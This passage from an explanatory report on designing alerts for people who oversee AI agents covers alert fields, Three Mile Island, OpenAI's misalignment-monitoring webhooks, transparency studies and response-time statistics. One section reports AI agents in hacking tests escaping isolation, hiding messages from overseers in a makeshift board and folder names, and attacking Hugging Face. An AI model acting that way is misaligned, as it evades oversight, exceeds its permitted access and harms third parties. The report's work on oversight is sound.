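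| 5. What the system is doing now, and whether that is confirmed | To avoid assuming that the danger is over |
| 6. The actions open to her, and how to take them | To act without searching for a manual |
| 7. Who owns the case | To know that nobody else is handling it |
| 8. Where the raw records are | To check a doubt, and to investigate afterwards |

This order starts with what she needs to decide whether to get out of bed. It suits alerts that allow several minutes for a response. When only seconds remain, the action has to come first and may be the whole message, as in the cockpit warning "Pull up", which sounds when an aircraft is about to hit the ground.

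The second field separates a measurement, such as "6,200 records deleted since 03:00", from a guess about its cause, such as "the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy". If the alert contains only the guess and she knows it is wrong, she may dismiss the whole alert. If it also gives the count, she can reject the guess and still see that records are disappearing. The same separation might have helped the operator who ignored a high-level alarm because he believed his tank was empty. He would have found it harder to explain away a message that two instruments showed the level rising than one that said only "high level".

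An alert should also give the reader something to compare a measurement with. Hospital monitors raise repeated alarms over marathon runners, whose healthy resting heart rate can be below the usual limit. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, use this example to argue for showing each value beside its past and expected values. They drew this and thirteen other design rules from a review of 120 articles, and revised them after practitioners tried them out. The practitioners judged how useful the rules were for evaluating a design, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in people's responses. In the database case, the comparison would be "this job normally deletes none".

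The alert should give the deadline as a clock time because a duration becomes wrong while the message waits. In the invented case, the monitor sends the alert at 03:02 and the engineer sees it at 03:05. If the alert reads "12 minutes left" and she counts from when she picks up the phone, she will think she has until 03:17, but the backup destroys the last good copy at 03:15. The deadline should also be the latest time she can send the stop command, which is 03:14 because stopping the agent takes a minute. A team spread over several countries needs the time zone too.

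For each action, the reader needs to know how to take it, how long it takes to work and whether she can undo it. She also needs to know that she already has permission to take it, or she may spend her remaining minutes phoning a manager to ask.

An alert needs a named owner, especially when it goes to a group. If five engineers receive the same message, each can reasonably assume that another has started on it.

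The link to the records goes last in the alert because a recipient who sees it near the top may investigate before acting. She must also be able to open it on her own phone with her own password, and somebody should check this before she needs it.

### A light that showed the command

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows why an alert needs the fifth field. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light only showed whether the mechanism that opened the valve had power, and that power had gone off as intended.

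Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes before someone closed a second valve behind the first, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Part of the reactor core melted. The operators had other evidence that the first valve was open, including a high temperature in the pipe leading from it. They attributed the heat to a small leak they already knew about, which was easier to accept because they believed the valve had closed.

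The light worked correctly, but the operators misunderstood what it measured. A label such as "close command sent" would not have implied that the valve had closed. After the accident, the NRC required plants to install a direct indication of each relief valve's position.

A program can easily make the same mistake by displaying "agent stopped" as soon as it sends a stop command. If the agent was deleting records, confirmation has to come from the database. For example, the command was sent at 03:12, and the deletion log shows no new entries since 03:13. Until there is such confirmation, the accurate status is "stop command sent, not confirmed".

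### Warning signs that did not reach the people in charge

Information can also get lost between teams. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The signs had begun two months earlier, and several groups at OpenAI had each seen some of them. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

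| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access | The published accounts describe no wider response |
| 27 June | Security staff traced suspicious network activity to the tests and the message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a software package server | They shut the server down, revoked the agents' passwords and blocked the routes they had found |
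| 7 July | – | Hacking tests resumed |

The message board ran on that package server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. They rebuilt the server because it was compromised, which incidentally erased the messages. On 8 July the agents set up a new board by writing messages in folder names, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

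The May team could have described what it saw as "an agent used the package server in an unexpected way" or as "agents that we believed to be isolated are sharing ways out." Only the second includes a consequence, which would have given the July leaders a reason to keep the tests closed after repairing the server. The second also contains an inference, which the team would have had to mark as one. OpenAI does not explain whether the May team described the activity too narrowly or never reported it to the response leaders. The June responders had already identified the message board, but the July leaders did not learn about it even from them, although the two groups did similar work.

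Clearer wording helps only if the reader is willing to act. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives about inadequate monitoring of the models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. The emails raised a general concern and may not have mentioned the message board, but they apparently led to no changes.

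OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It is now writing a protocol that defines which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who decides whether to pause or restart a test. The protocol will settle two of the eight fields in advance, the owner and the available actions, but someone will still have to describe the behaviour so that a person from another team can see why it matters.

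### OpenAI's alerts to developers

OpenAI also sends alerts to other companies. It monitors agents that run on its Astra models for cases where an agent may have misunderstood its instructions while reading or moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. Customers can receive these alerts by webhook, an automatic message from one company's server to another's. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the webhook contains the alert's identification number but none of its details. The customer's software must use that number, and a key with the right permission, to fetch the rest.

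The rest is short too. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* gives an example in which the category is "potentially_unintended_data_access" and the reason is "Potentially unintended data access." The reason merely repeats the category with spaces and a full stop. Set against the eight fields, the fetched alert looks like this:

| Field | In OpenAI's alert | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened and where | One of four categories, the model, a request number | The job, the system and the data |
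| Observed and inferred | A suspicion, marked "potentially" | What the agent actually did |
| Consequence | – | Everything |
| Deadline | – | Everything |
| Current state | Whether OpenAI registered a block | Whether the agent stopped |
| Actions | – | Everything |
| Owner | – | Everything |
| Raw records | Request and response numbers | The records themselves |

The alert includes its creation time, but as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. In the example, 1787659200 means noon on 25 August 2026, Greenwich time.

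The "request_paused" field is the most likely to mislead. When it is true, OpenAI has registered a block on the conversation, but both reference pages warn that this does not confirm that the agent stopped. Someone who reads "request_paused: true" at night will probably conclude that the agent has paused, the same kind of error as with the light at Three Mile Island. The name "block_registered" would be harder to misread. Even a real stop may come too late, because the monitor runs alongside the agent and may flag a deletion only after it has finished. Some kinds of request never stop automatically, although the customer still receives the alert.

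These alerts go to software, and OpenAI expects customers to build on them. A message with few details does no harm if a program fetches the rest, finds the job in the customer's own records and writes a proper alert for a person, but it becomes dangerous when a busy team forwards it straight to the on-call phone. OpenAI's documentation contains much of what the person on call would need. It tells customers to send no further actions to the agent, avoid automatic retries, save the records, and compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The customer has to copy those steps into its own alert, because someone woken at night is unlikely to look for a documentation page.

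OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* points people who use ChatGPT directly to a "Review findings" button, which gives a full explanation of what the monitor found. The page also advises readers to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. That is a good instruction because it gives an uncertain person something safe to do.

### Privacy as a reason for thin alerts

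OpenAI has a good reason to put little information in an alert. An explanation of what an agent did with a hospital's files may contain patients' details, and a webhook can pass them on to a chat channel, a paging company or a phone's lock screen, where other people may see them. If the alert contains only a reference number, anyone who wants the details must show that they have permission to see them.

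By default, OpenAI may keep prompts and the model's answers in its monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Some customers choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep this material after processing it. For these customers, the reason in the alert is blank, and the help page warns that OpenAI can't give a detailed explanation. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's business customers must accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A provider that keeps the conversation can use it to explain an alert, but the customer's confidential data then stays on the provider's computers for a month.

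Privacy doesn't justify every omission, though. OpenAI derives the reason from the category alone, and zero-retention customers still receive the category, so leaving the reason empty doesn't hide any information. A deadline or an owner's name wouldn't disclose customer data either, but OpenAI leaves those out because only the customer knows them.

The customer is also entitled to see its own data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which customers receive full alerts while OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity. OpenAI's API reference, *Safety*, already lists a generated explanation that is "temporarily available" for some zero-retention alerts, which seems inconsistent with the help page. Together, these sources suggest that OpenAI can send customers a useful explanation without showing their conversations to its own staff.

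Until full alerts are routine, a company with zero retention at OpenAI needs its own records to investigate an alert. It can look up what happened if it stores the request numbers along with each action its agents take. Without those records, it has only the category of suspicion given in the alert. The customer's software should also fetch any temporary explanation as soon as the webhook arrives, without waiting for a person to click.

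The same approach works for any alert. The message can name the table and give the number of deleted records without naming any customers, and it can link to the sensitive details on a page that requires a login.

### Rewriting a cryptic alert

In the alert "Anomaly 0.97, class 4, run 8841", the engineer needs only the run number, which she can use to find the job. Class 4 is the monitor's code for destructive changes to live data, so the new alert should describe the change in words.

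The score is the most misleading part, because it measures only how unusual the activity is by the monitor's standards, but 0.97 looks like a 97% chance that the problem is real. In the earlier example with 109 alerts a day, just 8% were real, and all 109 might have had high scores. She needs a recommendation that takes this uncertainty into account. Suppose that stopping a harmless job sets work back by an hour and losing the records sets it back by 500 hours. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 1 in 500. A chance of 8% is far above that, so the alert can give a firm instruction even though most alerts are false alarms.

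| Field | New text | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What happened and where | WARNING: The nightly clean-up agent (run 8841) is deleting live customer records in the Accounts database. | Alert database; scheduler |
| Observed and inferred | Observed: 6,200 records deleted since 03:00. This job normally deletes none. Inferred, not checked: the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy. | Deletion log; monitor |
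| Consequence | If nobody stops it, the 03:15 backup will overwrite the last good copy and the loss will be permanent. | Rationalization; backup schedule |
| Deadline | Give the stop command by 03:14 UTC. | Backup time minus one minute to stop the agent |
| Current state | Still deleting at 03:02. Nobody has sent a stop command. | Deletion log; command log |
| Actions | Press "Stop run 8841". This takes about a minute, and you can restart the job tomorrow. If you know the deletion is planned, press "Planned". If you are unsure, stop it. | Rationalization |
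| Owner | Ruth Kessler, on call. You may stop this run without asking anyone. | Rota; company policy |
| Raw records | Deletion log and agent's activity (login required). Monitor reference: class 4, score 0.97. | Links made from the run number |

The rationalization team can write the consequence and the actions long before a fault occurs, leaving blanks for the run number and the times. Software fills these in from the scheduler and the logs within seconds. Only the inferred cause has to be written at the time of the fault, by a person or another AI model. If there is no reliable evidence of the cause, "cause unknown" is better than a guess, and the engineer can stop the agent without knowing why it went wrong.

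The old codes stay in the last line, where the monitor's maintainers can find them the next morning. The first line has to make sense on its own, since a locked phone may show nothing else.

Each statement about the current state carries a time because it can become false while she reads it. If she presses the button at 03:09, the message should change to "Stop command sent 03:09, not confirmed". Once the log shows the deletions have ended, it can change to "Deletions ended 03:10, confirmed by the database". If records are still disappearing at 03:11, the alert should show that the command has failed and give her another way to stop the deletions, such as revoking the agent's database password.

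## How much explanation an alert should carry

The rewritten alert is about 130 words and takes roughly half a minute to read. A shorter alert saves time only if the reader can fill in what it leaves out, and extra explanation is worth reading only if it improves decisions. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with simulated drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

### Leaving out what the listener already knows

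In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to watch over four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, including each drone's battery level, altitude and wind speed. In each 17-second scene, three or four numbers crossed a danger threshold, and the participant had to click on them. The numbers didn't flash or change colour, so people could catch a problem only by reading the right number or understanding a spoken alert. Each person played 20 scenes, half of them after a briefing that covered 75% of the problems to come and half after one that covered only 30%.

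Participants heard alerts from one of two assistants, which had the same limited speaking time. For 56 participants, the assistant named each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose, and could only beep once its speaking time ran out. The other 58 heard alerts from a planner, a program that uses a model of what the listener already expects to choose which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. If the briefing had covered drone 3's battery, the alert might be just "battery low", which left time for another problem.

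| | Full alerts | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems caught after a 75% briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Problems caught after a 30% briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Briefed problems that got an alert | 75.0% | 55.4% |
| Unbriefed problems that got an alert | 38.3% | 94.1% |
| Scenes in which people found the assistant helpful | 83.8% | 92.9% |

After the fuller briefing, the difference in problems caught was small enough to be chance. After the thinner one, people with the planner caught 11.5 percentage points more of the problems and reacted about half a second sooner. The two groups reported similar mental demand and frustration at the end, though the study could have missed a small difference. It gives no sign that people minded filling the gaps.

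The theory behind the planner predicted the largest gain for well-briefed listeners, who can fill in what the shortest messages leave out. Instead, listeners with the thinner briefing gained more because of how each assistant used its speaking time. The full alerts described events in order, so they often repeated the briefing and ran out of time before the scene ended. They covered none of the 332 problems that arose late, and people caught fewer than half of those. The planner covered 83% of the late problems, and people caught nearly 90%. The choice of which problems to cover mattered much more for people with the thinner briefing, who depended on the alerts, than for those with the fuller briefing, who could find most problems without one.

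Choosing the right problems may therefore have helped more than shortening the alerts. Over the 20 scenes, the planner gave only 49 alerts, compared with the other assistant's 40. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the planner changed the choice, timing and wording of alerts together. A fairer test of short wording would compare short alerts with full ones, putting the unbriefed problems first in both.

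A shortened alert took 1.7 seconds to speak, compared with 2.8 for a full one. After it ended, people needed about 0.6 seconds longer to work out which drone it meant, but they still clicked half a second sooner overall. However, they never found the right number for 4.7% of the shortened alerts, compared with 2.1% of the full ones. Saving half a second may be worth the extra failures in a 17-second scene, where it makes room for another alert, but not when there are 12 minutes to respond and a database is at stake.

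Unlike an on-call team, the planner also had an accurate model of its listener, because the experimenters had written the briefings, and its alerts used a small, fixed vocabulary. A company can't be sure what its on-call engineer knows, since she may have been on holiday when the team announced the clean-up job. Familiar information is also less of a burden in text than in speech, because a reader can skip it. A written alert should therefore leave out only what everyone on the rota certainly knows, such as what the Accounts database is for. If several alerts of equal priority are waiting, the one that nobody could have expected should go first.

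People who used the planner caught more problems but didn't describe the scene more accurately afterwards. An engineer may likewise stop the right job but be unable to explain the incident to the morning shift, so she will need the records even after a successful response.

### Showing the system's reasoning

When an alert recommends an action, it can also explain why. Researchers call this transparency, and many of them use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, with three levels that resemble Endsley's levels of situation awareness. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the levels as follows, with examples added here from the database case:

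| Level | What the system shows | In the database alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goals and proposed action | Stop run 8841 |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the proposal | The job has deleted 6,200 records and normally deletes none |
| 3 | The expected outcome, and how uncertain it is | Stopping the job should save the last good copy |

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, compared three levels of transparency in software that helped people direct a group of uncrewed vehicles. The software recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative for every mission. More transparency improved people's performance without adding to their workload or slowing them down. Earlier research had found that it improved performance but also increased workload and slowed people down.

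Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* and found much the same. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals. Results varied with the task and the display, and about half of the experiments had a military setting.

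Explaining the reasoning seems to help more than stating how sure the system is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which more transparency led to more accurate decisions, faster correct decisions and lower workload. Telling people that the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve their accuracy. This supports putting the number of deletions near the beginning of the alert and the monitor's score of 0.97 at the end.

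Showing more of the software's reasoning doesn't always improve decisions. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, had people choose between two vehicles for a series of missions, with software advice that was wrong 20% of the time. At the higher level of transparency, a bar chart showed how the software had scored each vehicle. If the software had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart, so an attentive person could spot the mistake. The chart made decisions faster but no more accurate. When the researchers pooled these results with those of their earlier experiments, transparency did improve accuracy, so it probably helps, but not reliably.

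One possible reason is that an explanation makes advice more convincing whether or not it is right. Tatasciore and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which transparency made people more likely to agree with the software but no better at rejecting its mistakes.

People could also choose, mission by mission, whether to see the fuller reasoning. They chose to see it on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. They did not choose it more often when a mistake would cost them more money, and having the choice didn't improve their accuracy. These results suggest that people may not open a link to supporting detail when the stakes are high, though designers often assume they will. Any fact that could reverse the decision therefore belongs in the text that everyone sees.

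Participants in these experiments sat at a screen expecting the next recommendation, so they had no interruption to recover from. The results support giving a reason and a consequence in an alert, but they don't show how many words a person can absorb just after waking up.

### Letting a language model write the summary

Templates work for faults someone foresaw. A language model can also describe an unexpected fault and condense thousands of log entries in seconds. Much of the evidence on whether this helps comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's computers for attacks.

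Analysts find language models useful for understanding what they are looking at. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) followed 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over 10 months. They used it mainly to interpret technical material and build context, and made the decisions themselves. But they chose when to ask for help, whereas a summary inside an alert reaches the reader before she has formed her own view.

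Evidence on speed is encouraging but weak. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), describes Microsoft's randomised trial of Security Copilot with 149 novices. Those who had the assistant worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. The survey gives these figures little weight because Microsoft was testing its own product and the trial was neither blinded nor peer reviewed. Novices also have more to gain from help than experienced staff.

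*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or added errors. When analysts and the model wrote the summaries together, the work took less effort and the summaries were easier to read. Joint writing suits a report due the next day better than an alert that must go out within seconds.

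*AlertGuardian* (2026), which tests machine-written summaries of cloud computing faults, reports better results. The summaries were right 98.5% of the time about whether anyone needed to act, but only 90.5% of the time about the root cause. Two engineers rated their relevance 4.9 out of 5. Summaries that engineers rate highly can still name the wrong cause fairly often, which is a good reason to mark the cause as inferred.

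A summary may also mislead because the software couldn't find the evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested software that investigates security alerts and either dismisses them or passes them to an analyst. The test set had 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were real attacks. Existing approaches often dismissed real attacks when they retrieved no records. The paper's own system, AIDA, always found some records before dismissing an attack, and it missed seven, or about 3%. Four of those seven were among the ten attacks for which at least one search had returned nothing. Ten cases are very few, but they suggest that a summary should list its failed searches, so that an engineer can tell whether the change calendar showed no planned deletion or did not load.

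Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5, a 2025 model, sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly into attacks and false alarms. But half of those alerts were real, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would sort alerts that are mostly false. As errors become rarer, readers also have less reason to look for them.

### How readers treat a wrong summary

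*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of an AI agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs it couldn't find the child's price and used an estimate, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The researchers then tried several ways of summarising the agent's work. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two designs, so these figures are only roughly comparable. People's explanations are consistent with the gap, though, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A tidy step-by-step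 account of what a monitor did could reassure an engineer in the same way.

In the final study, 12 people judged some answers using the agent's ordinary record and others using a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to its evidence.

| | Ordinary record | Linked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
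| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The summary saved time but made people more confident when they were wrong. This may be partly because it repeated the agent's own claims. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display put a green tick beside it. There were only twelve participants, too few to establish the size of any of these effects, and all of them worked for a large technology company.

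A larger study found the same mixture of confidence and error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. When the agent's code contained a defect but passed the study's hidden checks, participants often missed the defect and remained highly confident. When a defect caused a visible failure, they readily noticed something was wrong. A summary that wrongly calls a problem harmless removes this kind of visible sign.

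Both studies mainly used tasks the researchers chose, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that much of the research on overseeing AI relies on artificial checking tasks. A real emergency also leaves less time for checking.

Whether to include a machine-written summary depends on how well people would manage without one. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers stop 95% of real problems in time after reading a correct summary, but only 30% after one that wrongly calls the problem harmless. Then:

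problems stopped in time = 95% − 65% × share of summaries that are wrong

If engineers would stop 80% of problems without a summary, summaries help as long as fewer than about 23% of them are wrong (15 ÷ 65). With an hour instead of 12 minutes, engineers might stop 94% by reading the logs themselves, and summaries would do harm if more than about 1.5% were wrong (1 ÷ 65). An error rate of 3%, similar to AIDA's, would therefore be acceptable with 12 minutes but not with an hour. Machine-written summaries are most valuable when the reader has no time to investigate, but she is also least able to catch their mistakes then.

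### An alert in three layers

A layered layout lets people stop reading as soon as they know enough. The first line tells them whether to act, a short paragraph helps them choose the action, and the records let them check the claims. The eight fields of the database alert fit into these layers:

| Layer | Text | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| One line | WARNING: Clean-up agent is deleting live customer records. Stop run 8841 by 03:14 UTC. | Template, filled in from measurements |
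| Short paragraph | 6,200 records deleted since 03:00; this job normally deletes none. Still deleting at 03:02. The 03:15 backup will make the loss permanent. Stopping takes a minute, and you can restart the job tomorrow. Ruth Kessler is on call and may stop it without asking. Possible cause, not checked: the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy. The change calendar did not load. | Template, except that a language model may suggest the cause |
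| Records | Deletion log, agent's activity and change calendar, each linked to the sentence it supports | The original systems, with no rewriting |

The first line takes about four seconds to read and the paragraph about 20. If the person has 20 seconds to respond, only the first line is useful.

The evidence is strongest for the short paragraph, because the transparency experiments show that including reasons and expected outcomes usually improves people's decisions without slowing them down. The evidence for the single line is less direct. Das and colleagues found that people can act on very brief alerts, but their participants were awake, had read a briefing and were waiting for something to go wrong. The better argument for the single line is that a locked phone may not display more than that.

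Participants in the Microsoft studies asked for an overview with details they could open. Linking claims to evidence seemed to speed up their checking but did not clearly make their judgements more accurate. People may not open details more often when the stakes are high, so records behind a link help someone who already has doubts but are a poor safeguard against a convincing mistake. None of these experiments tested all three layers together on people answering real alerts.

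If a check is essential, the alert has to require it, preferably without delaying the safe action. In the database case, "Stop run 8841" should work with a single press, because a mistaken stop loses only an hour of work. The "Planned" button lets the deletions continue, so it could require the number of the approved change before it closes the alert. An engineer who has merely accepted a reassuring summary will have to look for that number in the change calendar.

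## Measuring how long people take to respond

An engineer who must find a change number before dismissing an alert will make fewer careless mistakes but take longer to answer. Whether the extra minute matters depends on how long people at the company already take. The engineer in the invented case used 10 of her 12 minutes, but the company would have to time many responses to learn how often one would take more than 12.

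### Timing each step

Paging software usually records when it sent an alert and when somebody acknowledged it. On the engineer's night, those times are minutes 2 and 6, so the record would show an answer after 4 minutes, although she didn't give the stop command until minute 12. To measure its response times, the company has to log the other steps too:

| Event | Source of the time | Minute |
|---|---|---|
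| The problem starts | Deletion log, read afterwards | 0 |
| The monitor sends the alert | Monitor's log | 2 |
| The alert reaches the phone | Delivery receipt | 2 |
| The engineer opens it | Paging app | 5 |
| She acknowledges it | Paging app | 6 |
| She first looks at the records | Access log | 7 |
| She gives the deciding command | Command log | 12 |
| The deletions end | Database | 13 |

No log records when someone understands the problem, but it happens between opening the alert and giving the command. If alerts reach the phone and stay unopened, the company needs a louder ringtone or a second person on call. If people acknowledge quickly but are slow to decide, the alert probably needs rewriting. The clocks on all these systems have to agree, because if the command log's clock is two minutes behind, a 10-minute response will be recorded as 8 minutes.

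The response ends with the command that settles the case. That command may record a decision to do nothing, so pressing "Planned" can end the response just as pressing "Stop run 8841" can. The command also has to be the right one, so if the engineer stops the wrong job first and stops run 8841 four minutes later, her response ends at the second command.

Real and false alerts need separate records of response times. In the earlier example of 109 alerts a day, 100 were false, so a combined figure would mostly show how fast people dismiss false alerts.

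### Alerts that nobody answers

Suppose the company measures 20 night-time alerts, and a second engineer takes over any that is still open after 20 minutes. The first engineer gives a command after 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 19 minutes. She doesn't answer the other three in time.

For those three, the company knows only that her response would have taken more than 20 minutes. Statisticians call such observations censored. It is tempting to delete them because they have no response time, but they are the slowest responses of all, and without them the engineer looks faster than she is:

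| | Unanswered alerts deleted | Unanswered alerts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Answered within 12 minutes | 88% | 75% |
| 90th percentile | 14 minutes | Over 20 minutes |

The 90th percentile is the time within which 90% of responses arrive, so unlike the mean, it directly shows whether a window is long enough. The 17 answers have a mean of 8.1 minutes, well under the 12-minute window, yet a quarter of all 20 alerts missed that window. The true mean for all 20 is unknown because three response times are missing, and entering each of them as 20 minutes would still make the mean too low.

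Alerts can also drop out early. If a problem clears itself after 5 minutes, the engineer may never respond, and the company learns only that she would have taken more than 5. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, can handle cut-offs at different times. At each response, it updates the estimated share of alerts that are still unanswered:

new share = old share × (open alerts − responses) ÷ open alerts

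A company sends five alerts and tracks each for 12 minutes. Three get a response, after 4, 6 and 9 minutes. One problem clears itself after 5 minutes, and the last alert is still open at the end. At minute 4, one of the five open alerts is answered, so the estimated unanswered share falls to 4/5, or 80%. By minute 6, one alert has been answered and one problem has cleared itself, which leaves three open. One of those three is answered, and the share falls to 80% × 2/3 = 53%. At minute 9, one of the remaining two is answered, and the share falls to 53% × 1/2 = 27%. The company should expect about 27% of such alerts to remain unanswered after 12 minutes. Counting the alert whose problem cleared itself as unanswered would have given 40%.

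The method assumes that people would have answered the self-clearing alerts at the usual speed. The estimate will be wrong if engineers deliberately ignore alerts they expect to clear.

### How many responses to measure

Slow responses are rare, so a small sample may not include any. Suppose the company wants a time that at least 95% of responses will meet, and plans to use the slowest response it has measured. Each response has a 95% chance of being faster than the true 95th percentile. The chance that all of them are faster, which would make the slowest one too short to use, is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for every response. With 59 responses, that chance is just under 5%:

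1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951

So 59 independent responses are enough for 95% confidence that the slowest exceeds the true 95th percentile, and 58 fall just short. Higher percentiles need many more:

| Percentile | Responses needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90th | 29 |
| 95th | 59 |
| 99th | 299 |
| 99.9th | 2,995 |

With only 20 responses, the company can be just 64% confident that the slowest one took at least as long as the 95th percentile. Even with 59, the slowest response gives only a cautious upper limit, because it may be far above the 95th percentile. If one of the 59 alerts got no answer, the slowest response time is unknown and the company doesn't have a limit yet.

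Independent answers are hard to collect. Fifty-nine answers from one quick engineer are weak evidence of how fast her colleagues respond, and ten alerts from a single outage are closer to one observation than to ten. The answers also have to come from matching conditions, so those from weekday afternoons can't fill gaps in the night figures. A team that gets two urgent alerts a month at night would need two and a half years to collect 59, by which time some of the staff and much of the software would have changed. Drills can supply more answers, but people who expect a drill will probably answer it faster than a real alert.

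### How much response times vary

Driving research has produced the largest collection of measurements. Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total, nearly all in simulators. Take-over time ran from the request, or from the dangerous event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

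The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Two of the experiments show why. In one, people who had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 0.24 seconds. In the other, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown averaged 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

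All 520 figures in the analysis are group averages or medians. Their standard deviation, 1.45 seconds, describes how experiments differ from one another, so it does not show how long the slowest drivers take. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They add that the analysis covered the speed of the takeover and not its quality, so a driver who grabs the wheel quickly and swerves into the next lane still has a short take-over time.

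Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take back control of a simulated car when they had no reason to hurry. The drivers were travelling at a simulated 70 miles per hour and either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so even people who had answered one less than a minute earlier could be slow to answer the next.

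The range is more useful to a designer than an average, as the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) also advises. But this range comes from only 26 people. If each had responded once, there would have been a 74% chance that the slowest response time exceeded the true 95th percentile. Retesting the same people shows more about how each of them varies, but not how other kinds of driver would respond.

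### Surprise and difficult diagnoses

People respond faster when they know what is coming. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took over about 1 second sooner the second time than the first. They were about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request from a schedule, the traffic or the weather, though few experiments tested this. Ninety-two of the 129 experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so the average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for a driver facing a first takeover request.

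Surprise can also change what people do. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a simulator experiment by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots the emergencies that pilots practise in training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies came in ways the pilots didn't expect, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, explains that a startled pilot may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

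The pilots already knew the right actions, so the difficulty probably lay in recognising when to use them. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a simulator study in which Gillen tested crews in two surprising situations. At high altitude, a crew's success depended most on identifying the problem. At low altitude, managing time was a significant factor. Targeted training helped crews in both situations.

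Given these results, a company that tests its engineers every month with the same fake deletion may wrongly conclude that they can handle a new problem as quickly as the familiar one. Surprised pilots found it hard to recognize the problem. An alert that names it should help, but none of these flying experiments tested such an alert.

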